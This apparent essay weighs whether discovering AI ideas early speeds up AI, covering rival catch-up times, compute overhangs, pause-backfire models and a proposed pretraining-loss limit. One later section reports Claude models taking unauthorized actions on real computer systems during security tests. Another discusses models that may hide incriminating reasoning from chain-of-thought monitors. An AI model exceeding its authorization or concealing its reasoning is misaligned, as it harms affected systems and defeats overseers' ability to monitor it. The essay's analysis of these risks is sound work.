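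Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason is a more recent example. According to the RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, researchers had explored the main ideas before OpenAI's o1 made them popular in 2024. The lecture cites evidence that the training became practical only with the base models of about that year, because earlier models were not good enough to learn from it. Training had also become more stable. Building the better base models took both compute and research.

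These examples are a biased sample, because people remember ideas that succeeded after a delay. Some ideas came into use with little delay. For example, Google was using a Transformer in its search engine two years after publishing the design.

### When the first success shapes the hardware

The order of discoveries can have a lasting effect even when an early idea saves no time. Once convolutional networks succeeded on GPUs, chipmakers began designing processors specifically for matrix multiplication, the operation these networks use most. Hooker argues that this specialization made other approaches more expensive to try.

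Researchers introduced capsule networks in 2017 to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as trouble recognizing an object after it has been rotated. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, so researchers could not easily test large ones. They may also have been a worse idea than convolutional networks, but that is difficult to tell without such tests.

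Chipmakers have good reasons to support established designs. Hooker reports that a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and made commercial sense only if people would use it for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips tuned for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by refining it repeatedly.

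*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them. An idea could therefore matter more while engineers are still deciding what the next chip should do than it would two years later.

### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, R1 scores 139 and o1-preview scores 135. The full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December, scores 142.

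The same data, which run to December 2025, show how long other companies took to match several of OpenAI's models:

| OpenAI model | First company to match its score | First Chinese company to match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Anthropic, 12 months | Alibaba, 18 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek, 4 months | DeepSeek, 4 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Google, 4 months | Alibaba, 7 months |
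| o3 (April 2025) | xAI, 3 months | None after 8 months |

The scores are uncertain by several points, enough to move some of these dates by months. Companies also have their models for some time before release, which the release dates don't count. Even so, no lead in the table lasted much more than a year before a rival caught up.

These times measure how long rivals took to catch up when they already knew what was possible. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but competitors learned from its announcement that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment. DeepSeek also had a head start, because in February 2024 it had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1.

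#### Chinese labs with fewer chips

Chinese labs offer a partial test of what happens when methods spread but compute does not. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market.

The simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a Chinese lab learns every new method immediately but has a quarter of an American lab's training compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, the Chinese lab will reach each level of effective compute about five months later. The measured delays of four to eight months or more are similar, though the real compute gap differs between companies and methods don't spread instantly.

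DeepSeek matched o1-preview with few chips when reasoning training was new and needed little compute. Chinese companies took longer to match o1, and none had matched o3 by mid-December 2025. American companies, meanwhile, were catching up with OpenAI in three or four months. One would expect this pattern if chips mattered more as companies scaled up the method, but it is based on only three models.

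Chinese labs have also rented chips in data centers abroad, so export controls have not shown the full effect of a chip shortage. In the same model, a lab that lost half its training compute to such a shortage would fall about another 80 days behind. It would fall further behind over time if it also had fewer chips for experiments.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the test harder to interpret. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. A lab that copies outputs benefits from the compute another company used to produce them. A short delay could mean that compute matters little, or that Chinese labs are indirectly using American compute. If they are, they could follow closely behind the frontier without being able to reach the next milestone first.

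#### OpenAI and Anthropic

If nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's late-2025 speedup is right, Anthropic may have taken longer than DeepSeek to get the full benefit of reasoning training, even though it had far more chips. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI assistance with research had caused a second speedup on top of OpenAI's in 2024, the frontier might be moving four times as fast as before 2024.

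Anthropic had the basic idea well before late 2025. Epoch AI dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, to February 2025, five months after o1-preview. If nostalgebraist is right, the remaining delay came from learning to use the method at scale. That would fit a pattern in which labs pick up each other's ideas within months but take longer to scale them up.

METR's rival explanation is that AI systems now do much of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports this with company figures, including that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though more code need not mean more progress. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI should have seen a similar benefit if AI assistance were this powerful. OpenAI's data show that its researchers use about ten times as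 many tokens as in July but each run hardly any more experiments. This weakens METR's case, unless the researchers were short of compute or had started running better experiments.

A third account combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit a sudden improvement when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz says a jump alone fits the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR included.

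OpenAI's newer data complicate the idea that each company sped up only once. It published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code excluded from their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Loss is a different measure from benchmark performance, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but a change this large suggests that something important happened.

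OpenAI's pretraining gains with GPT-5.3 may have been another case of catching up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training, while Anthropic, Google and xAI were still getting large gains from pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had little advantage over it in pretraining, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

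gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, a researcher at OpenAI who found a better pretraining method in 2024 rather than 2025 gained the company very little, because it could not use either until 2026. OpenAI would have learned to scale pretraining after its rivals, just as Anthropic learned to scale reasoning after OpenAI.

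That is the simplest explanation of the public evidence, but METR saw internal data that outsiders cannot check. Both explanations could also be partly true, since a company can catch up on an old method faster when AI systems do the engineering.

A head start may change the date of the next frontier model even if another company later overtakes the leader. Reasoning models seem to have advanced the whole frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. The pattern on those three best fits an immediate jump when reasoning models arrived, after which they improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

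If o1 had come out six months later, this faster trend might have started six months later too. How much of that delay would remain today depends on why the trend was faster. Labs used little compute for reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total supply of chips. A lab that started late could scale up just as quickly and make up much of the lost time. The delay would last longer if the early reasoning models had also brought in money for more chips.

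### How often people find the same thing

Other fields have much longer records of people making the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Robert Merton, covers 264 cases, 179 of them with two discoverers. Merton thought many apparently unique discoveries would have had a second discoverer if the first discoverer's publication had not led others to stop their own work.

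Such lists show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both. In structural biology, where scientists register finished work before publication, more than one team was working on about 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else made the discovery first in about 2.5% of projects. For US patents, the figure is about 0.02%.

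From these rates, Clancy estimates that if a researcher dropped an idea, the odds are better than even that nobody else would publish it within 20 years, given a 2–3% chance each year that someone does. Important ideas attract more people, and if the annual chance is 10%, the probability that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%.

Even a 10% chance of rediscovery each year means an average wait of almost ten years. The chance within a year would have to be about 86% for the January paper's rival to arrive after six months on average. That may be realistic for an obvious improvement that every major AI lab is looking for, but it is a poor assumption for a typical scientific paper.

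Another objection to the old lists is that they count near-duplicates as the same discovery. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, but their bulbs were not equally useful. Michaël Bikard finds "paper twins" by looking for papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together. He told INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others.

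Counting only exact rediscoveries gives a lower total, but it can be too strict for judging a head start because it misses substitutes. If a commercial lab would have found a different method that saved the same amount of compute, the safety team's lead would still have ended. Christiano argued similarly about RLHF when he said supervised training could have made ChatGPT nearly as successful.

The leads most likely to last come from ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Few people look for such ideas, so if one researcher gives up, another may not take up the idea for decades. Backpropagation had at least three inventors, in 1963, 1976 and 1988 by Hooker's dates. The first was 13 years ahead of the second, but computers were too weak for anyone to do much with backpropagation.

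### The date without the early idea

To know what a head start was worth, we would need to know when the field would have reached the same milestone without it, and no historical case shows this. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that proving an invention was inevitable would mean running history more than once. Hooker likewise says it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

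The 130 days between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 don't measure how much later the field would have had reasoning models without OpenAI. DeepSeek might have taken much longer without knowing that the method worked. Google might have built one before either of them, and other researchers would have spent their time differently.

A scientific community that loses contact with the rest of the world is the closest thing to a second run of history. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialties during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked colleagues about one problem for 20 years before finding that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

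So an idea can go undiscovered for decades even when capable people could have found it. But Clancy also finds no clear sign that the end of Soviet isolation greatly changed the quality of mathematics. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them independently. AI has never had such a split, since Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers and test each other's models within days of release.

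## When unused computing power makes an early idea count

The idea for convolutional networks came before the hardware they needed. In other cases the hardware comes first, and finding the missing idea early can bring a milestone forward by nearly the whole head start. A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method could immediately use to much greater effect.

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of the chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 486 desktop processor from 1994. If someone had written that program in 1994, a computer could have beaten Kasparov about three years sooner. But Stockfish's developers improved it by having versions of it play each other in enormous numbers of games on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 could have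 run the finished program but probably lacked the computing power to develop it.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. If the two gains are independent, a 1988 computer running the 2003 algorithm would have been 43 times as fast as a 2003 computer running the 1988 algorithm.

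### Larger training runs and more copies

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about computing overhang in 2012. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, computing power is cheap and plentiful. AI systems could then spread across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people.

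AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses its title to describe a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is ready. In the opposite case, the software comes while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI costs a lot to run and stays rare.

These definitions are about running AI. Today's developers also need a great deal of compute to train a model first, so people now use "overhang" for two situations. In a training overhang, a lab could do a much larger training run than anyone has yet done. In a copying overhang, a lab could run a very large number of copies of a model as soon as training ends.

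A training overhang mostly affects when the next milestone arrives, because nobody has to wait for a new data center. A copying overhang has more effect on what happens afterwards. If the new model can do AI research, for example, the lab can immediately run many copies of it as researchers.

### Why the head start no longer shrinks

A milestone that needs both compute and ideas arrives only when the later of the two is ready. If a large enough data center opens two years before researchers would find the last missing idea, finding that idea up to two years sooner brings the milestone forward by the same amount.

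The same is true of the safety team's January paper if its method is the only thing missing. The milestone comes soon after January instead of soon after July. The commercial lab's later discovery makes no difference, because the milestone has already been reached.

An overhang also helps when ideas can replace compute. In the earlier example, a six-month lead across the whole algorithmic frontier brought an immediate milestone forward by only 3.4 months, because less compute was available at the earlier date. If there is already enough compute for the milestone, the lead brings it forward by the full six months.

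However, a lead can shrink while researchers look for other missing ideas. Suppose a milestone needs two more ideas, and a team finds the first one six months early. The second would normally take another two years to find. If research input grows fourfold a year, only about eight days of the lead remain when someone finds the second idea. An overhang therefore preserves a head start on the last missing idea, but may not preserve one on an idea several steps earlier.

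### How large a training run is possible now

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and training uses 40% of that peak:

- Operations per second: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19
- Time for 10^26 operations: 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

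Colossus 1 had that many chips in September 2024. Since then, the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months. If that trend has continued, the largest site in December 2026 has the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations | Operations in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 116 days | 8 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 × 10^26 |
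| 1.4 million | 2 days | 4 × 10^27 |

A real run of 10^26 operations probably couldn't finish in two days, because each training step depends on the one before and only so many chips can usefully share a step. The last column is a better guide. In 90 days, the largest site could do a training run about 40 times larger, so a substantial training overhang exists by this measure.

Labs may soon use some of the unused computing power. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That would take about a month at the largest site.

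The first row of the table bears on Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public while inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about as much compute as 25,000 H100s provide, less than 2% of the largest site. backslashN worries about what such small requirements mean for the plan. If smaller clusters are enough, a group outside the monitoring could apply a published method to chips it already has. Nesov thinks the risk depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which could be well above 10^26 operations.

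### How many copies could run

After a lab finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run it. A model needs about six operations per parameter for each token it trains on, and about two for each token it processes or generates afterwards. Suppose a model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, close to Nesov's guess for Opus 4, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training then takes about 10^26 operations:

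6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

The 100,000 chips that trained it in 29 days could then generate about 50 million tokens a second:

(4 × 10^19) / (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7

A toy calculation in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* arrives at 40 million forward passes a second, each producing one token. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for roughly a million copies. The talk contrasts this with the hundreds of people who work on advancing the best models at AI labs. devrandom, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), similarly expects that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies at once.

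A million copies is probably too high. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, because they spend much of the time moving data in and out of memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, there would be 100,000 copies. According to the talk, an early human-level system might also need to think for, say, a thousand passes to match what a researcher can produce quickly.

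Running the copies would also use chips needed for their experiments. A lab that used all 100,000 chips to run AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas, so a copying overhang speeds up research by much less than one would expect from the number of copies.

### What it would cost to redirect the chips

These calculations assume the chips are available, but labs already use them for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers. Demand also exceeds supply. The head of Google AI Studio, Google's developer platform, guessed that the gap was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap about 38-fold in a year, so the guess can only describe a short period, but it gives no reason to think Google has many idle chips.

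A similar objection came up in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had suggested that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. One participant found it surprising that a project would not already be using a lot of hardware if hardware was cheap and helpful. Another replied that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but added that the sudden change would then need explaining.

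So whether an overhang exists depends on how quickly a lab could redirect busy chips and what it would give up by doing so. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^27 operations takes about 700 million H100-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $1.4–2.1 billion, or about 14–21% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A lab with that budget could pay for such a run over three months without buying more chips, if enough of its existing chips were suitable.

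The lab's quickest source of computing power is its own experiments, which it could stop within days, but this would slow its search for other ideas. Taking chips from customers would cost revenue and might drive some customers to a rival permanently. Some of the chips would also be in different data centers or lack the fast connections that a large training run needs.

A lab would interrupt its other work only for a sufficiently good idea. It would have a strong reason to do so if a new method made a much larger run worthwhile for the first time, but if the method only improves efficiency by 10%, the lab can use it in the next scheduled run.

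An overhang can exist even when all chips are in use, if a new method would make them much more productive. For example, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten lets the next training run achieve what would otherwise take ten times the compute. But for such an overhang to exist, researchers must have overlooked a tenfold gain. That is less likely now that several large labs are searching for such gains than it was when few people worked on neural networks, though the labs could still miss a method that helps only at very large scale.

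The evidence therefore suggests a partial overhang. Within months, labs could probably carry out a training run ten times larger than most of Anthropic's 2026 runs, but they would have to give up something valuable to do it. If an idea justified that tradeoff, finding it early could bring powerful AI sooner by almost the full length of the head start, because the hardware already exists.

### Whether early ideas make later progress less abrupt

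Some safety researchers have argued that finding ideas early is safer because it uses up an overhang gradually. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a strong version of this argument. If AI advanced as fast as possible, the smartest systems would need nearly all of the world's computing hardware. No single breakthrough could then suddenly release thousands of very fast AI systems, and people would have time to adapt.

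The page calls this plan suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. Another problem is that even if training a model took every chip in the world for a month, those chips could run an enormous number of copies the next month.

#### Christiano's argument

Christiano made a more modest argument when he defended his work on RLHF, which was that people would have underestimated language models for longer if researchers had avoided it. He thought progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realized their mistake.

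The unused resource in this argument is mainly money. If investors overlook AI for several years, training runs stay small, and companies can increase them very quickly once investors take notice. Christiano preferred a world where the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where they cost $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when people can study systems close to the dangerous ones. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

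By Christiano's measure, there is still a lot of room for rapid scaling. A run of 10^26 operations costs at most about a fifth of even the lower figure. This cost excludes experiments and staff, but those don't limit how much larger the final run could be.

Suppose everyone who knows about a method with a gain of four withholds it for a year, while effective compute grows at the rate in the earlier example. Milestones during that year come up to 159 days later than they would have. The drawback is that 159 days' worth of ordinary progress arrives at once when the method becomes public. If nobody would have built on the method in the meantime, later milestones come on the same dates as if it had been public all along.

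#### Conjecture's reply

The AI safety company Conjecture responded to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that eliminating an overhang is the same as discovering AI capabilities sooner, so doing so can't avoid the dangers of speeding up AI.

Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to work through a problem step by step. It says a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then began training models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture believes the delay between the first discovery and public knowledge slowed AI progress drastically.

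The example supports both sides. If Conjecture is right, the world gained time because few people knew about the technique. But by the time labs adopted it, they could apply it to larger models than existed when users discovered it, as Christiano's argument implies. The two sides disagree about whether the extra time is worth more than smoother progress.

Conjecture doubted that a smoother path would be safe. Nobody has a good theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, and a technique that is harmless with GPT-3 may be harmful with GPT-4. If researchers extract every capability from current models as soon as possible, developers will build those capabilities into the next models sooner.

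Conjecture also argued that because progress is exponential, a small early advance has large effects later. Its graph shows a slightly higher curve reaching a dangerous level significantly earlier. This argument is less convincing because the gap in time shrinks as research input grows, even if the gap in capability widens. It is stronger if the compute is already available and only a last idea is missing, since the time gap then cannot shrink.

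Its warning about many people reasoning the same way is more convincing. If every safety researcher decides that one more advance makes little difference, their advances could add up to a substantial speedup.

### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* turns the overhang argument into equations. It represents AI capability as the sum of three logarithms:

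capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on training, hardware efficiency is operations per dollar, and software efficiency is capability per operation. Each can improve only by a fixed amount, and any improvement not yet used is an overhang.

An explosive takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, such as the point where AI can do more than 90% of cognitive work. Suppose reaching that threshold takes ten more factors of ten from software, investment and hardware combined. If a pause on algorithmic research removes one factor of ten from software, investment and hardware have to make up the difference. Takeoff then begins later, but with more software improvement still available.

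The model assumes that software has the largest overhang and that AI researchers can use it up fastest, which makes takeoff faster. It also assumes that more investment lets more AI researchers run. A training run that costs 100 times as much uses ten times as much data on a model ten times larger. If it takes the same time, the chips can afterwards run ten times as many copies of the model. Because the copies partly duplicate each other's work, ten times as many do only about three times as much research. Research speed therefore rises with the fourth root of investment.

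The numerical examples speed up investment instead of pausing research, since both leave more of the software overhang at takeoff:

| Assumption | Peak takeoff speed, ordinary investment | Peak takeoff speed, investment overhang used three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies has no effect | 25.5 | 28 |
| More investment allows more copies | 24 | 52 |

The speeds are measured in factors of ten of effective compute per year, and according to the post, only the relative changes are very meaningful. By itself, shifting progress from software to investment makes takeoff just 10% faster. Most of the increase to 52 comes from the additional copies, so the result depends heavily on the assumption about how much research those copies can do.

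That assumption is probably too generous. The post admits that labs may use more computation for each answer, which would leave room for fewer copies. Its equations don't include a separate limit from experiments, although the extra copies would need chips to test their ideas. The author also chose several parameters arbitrarily so that takeoff would begin around 2040.

The effect disappears if investment would reach its maximum before takeoff anyway. In that case, spending more now doesn't change how much investment or software improvement remains when takeoff starts. The danger of a faster takeoff exists mainly if powerful AI arrives soon.

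One commenter objected to treating the investment overhang as fixed. The world's supply of AI chips keeps growing, so a later takeoff may have more hardware, and early spending looks less harmful than it does in the model. Another pointed out that the model calculates how fast takeoff could go, but governments or companies might choose a much slower one. A pause could give them time to arrange it.

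The model also treats a pause on algorithms as separate from a limit on chips. If governments stopped both algorithmic research and the growth of computing power, investment and hardware could not make up for the missing software progress, and AI would not reach the threshold until the pause ended.

Whether a single early idea reduces the overhang, like whether it speeds up AI, depends on whether someone else would have found it in time. If the commercial lab would have found the January method by July anyway, and takeoff comes three years later, the software overhang at takeoff is almost the same with or without the early paper. If the paper no longer affects the date of takeoff by then, the safety team can't count on it to make takeoff slower either.

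## Whether the order of discoveries matters for safety

Even if compute determines when AI reaches a dangerous capability, discovering an idea early can change what people have learned and built by then.

Suppose the dangerous system depends on a particular training method. Without a head start, researchers would find the method 18 months before the system arrives. With a head start, they find it 24 months before it arrives, which gives them a third more time to study the method and lets them start on weaker systems. In the earlier example, algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold a year. During the extra six months, the best systems have roughly 120 to 580 times less effective compute than the dangerous one will have.

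A third more time adds less than a third more research, for the same reason that a lead in ideas shrinks. If the resources for safety research grow fourfold a year, the extra six months add only about 7% to the research done on the method before the dangerous system arrives. If they grow 1.87 times a year, the extra months add about 17%. The gain is closer to a third for work that more chips and staff can't speed up, such as watching how a method behaves over a year of ordinary use, or passing a law.

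### Protective technologies first

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, builds on this idea and recommends influencing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks from others. They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, defenses against the harm it does, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk. In AI, these could be, respectively, a training method that makes models more honest, a tool that repairs software before attackers can exploit it, and a narrow program that does a job people would otherwise give to a general-purpose agent.

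The case for working on protection is stronger if compute fixes the date when a danger from AI arrives. An advance that brings the defense six months closer then makes it available six months earlier relative to the danger. If the same advance also brought the danger six months closer, people would be no better prepared.

It also weakens the usual reason for keeping a safety method private, which is that the method might speed up AI. Suppose the method in the example also halves the compute needed for training. In the simple model, the dangerous system then arrives only about five days sooner if research input grows fourfold, or 23 days sooner if it grows 1.87-fold. These figures already assume that the people who would have found the method later put all the effort they save into other research. Six more months of study could easily outweigh that. The trade is worse if the method attracts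 lasting investment, or if the hardware already exists and only the method is missing.

If compute sets the date when a dangerous technology arrives, withholding ideas does little to delay it. A head start on a defense can also make little difference. If researchers would have found the defense a year before the dangerous technology arrived anyway, people will probably have it in time without the head start. Finding it early matters more if it would otherwise have come too late, or if people need years to put it into use.

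### Time to study a method

Training from human feedback is a good test of the value of extra time, because researchers had an early version five years before ChatGPT. Christiano worked on it partly to find out where it fails. He expected people to struggle to judge the consequences of more capable systems' actions, and thought researchers would learn more about this problem from a working system than from arguments. Several proposals for supervising stronger AI also build on it, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

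But people can see a problem early and still fail to solve it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents during security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in published documents about its models. The earlier warning may have made the incidents less severe, but it didn't prevent them.

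Some researchers also worried that human feedback would hide problems by teaching models to avoid behavior that looks bad. Christiano replied that labs would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers could still train models without human feedback to study them.

### Which designs become entrenched

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. People and other AI systems can read this chain of thought for signs of deception or a harmful plan. If developers had first succeeded with models that pass only internal numbers from one step to the next, they would have had no such text to monitor. Labs that have built their training and monitoring around one design have a reason to keep it, much as specialized chips gave researchers a reason to keep using convolutional networks.

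A lab could still abandon readable reasoning for something more efficient, and the reasoning could become less informative even if no one changes the design. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their pretraining improves. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to, which suggests that a model could also leave incriminating reasoning out of it.

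This evidence suggests that discovering readable reasoning first gave people a useful period of oversight, but that this period may end before the most dangerous systems arrive. It doesn't show that monitoring has already stopped working. How much this period helps depends on what researchers learn while they can still read the reasoning.

### When people take notice

Anthropic says the incidents during security tests also increased public discussion of "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

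The order of discoveries matters for safety because people respond to dangers they can see. Models learned to break into computer systems while investigators could still work out what the models had done. If models had first become good at hiding their actions, people might have learned of the danger later and from a worse incident. Even if compute sets the date when the most dangerous systems arrive, the order of earlier discoveries could change how much time governments have to prepare.

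Early attention can also lead governments to write rules for a technology that is about to change. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the laws then being drafted were mostly based on the assumption that AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. California and New York set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in their frontier AI laws, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25. Public attention also brings in money, as it did after ChatGPT, so it can undermine the assumption that the arrival date of powerful AI is fixed.

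### Who holds the lead

The order of discoveries can favor some companies over others. The article *no deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, suggests that moving away from pretraining could widen the gaps between AI companies, because some had not solved the problems that come with newer methods.

A new method can also help a company catch up with its rivals, as reasoning training did for DeepSeek when such training still needed little compute. If the method had first become useful only in enormous training runs, fewer companies could have copied it so quickly. Someone who wants a few careful companies to lead might prefer that order of events, while someone who fears concentrated power might prefer the one that happened.

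Rivals usually catch up within months, so a lead gained two years before a dangerous capability arrives may be gone by the time it does. Even if the lead lasts, the company ahead may not use it to be careful. The order of discoveries probably matters most shortly before AI starts speeding up its own development, because once it does, a lead of even a few days can mean a large difference in capability.

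### A limit on pretraining loss

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a policy that could change the order of advances. On November 22, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both fall as a model gets better at prediction.

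Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. A lab can measure loss before it starts reinforcement learning, and loss keeps falling after models have nearly reached the top score on ordinary tests.

Such a limit could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate.

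#### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't include what models learn from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

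| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Labs could also make their loss look worse than it should. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a lab would lose little by raising it, for example by changing how it ends a training run. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to ordinary text containing that letter. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to decide whether a new training objective was an improvement or a way around the limit.

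Kaplan's third objection is that a limit may change the order of discoveries. If labs can't improve pretraining, they may take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much more reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab plans to train a stronger base model in the spring and apply new reinforcement learning methods to it in the summer. Under a limit, it may instead apply those methods more heavily to its old base model, and train the stronger one only after the limit rises. The lab could have both advances by the following year either way, but under the limit researchers would have to deal with heavy reinforcement learning first.

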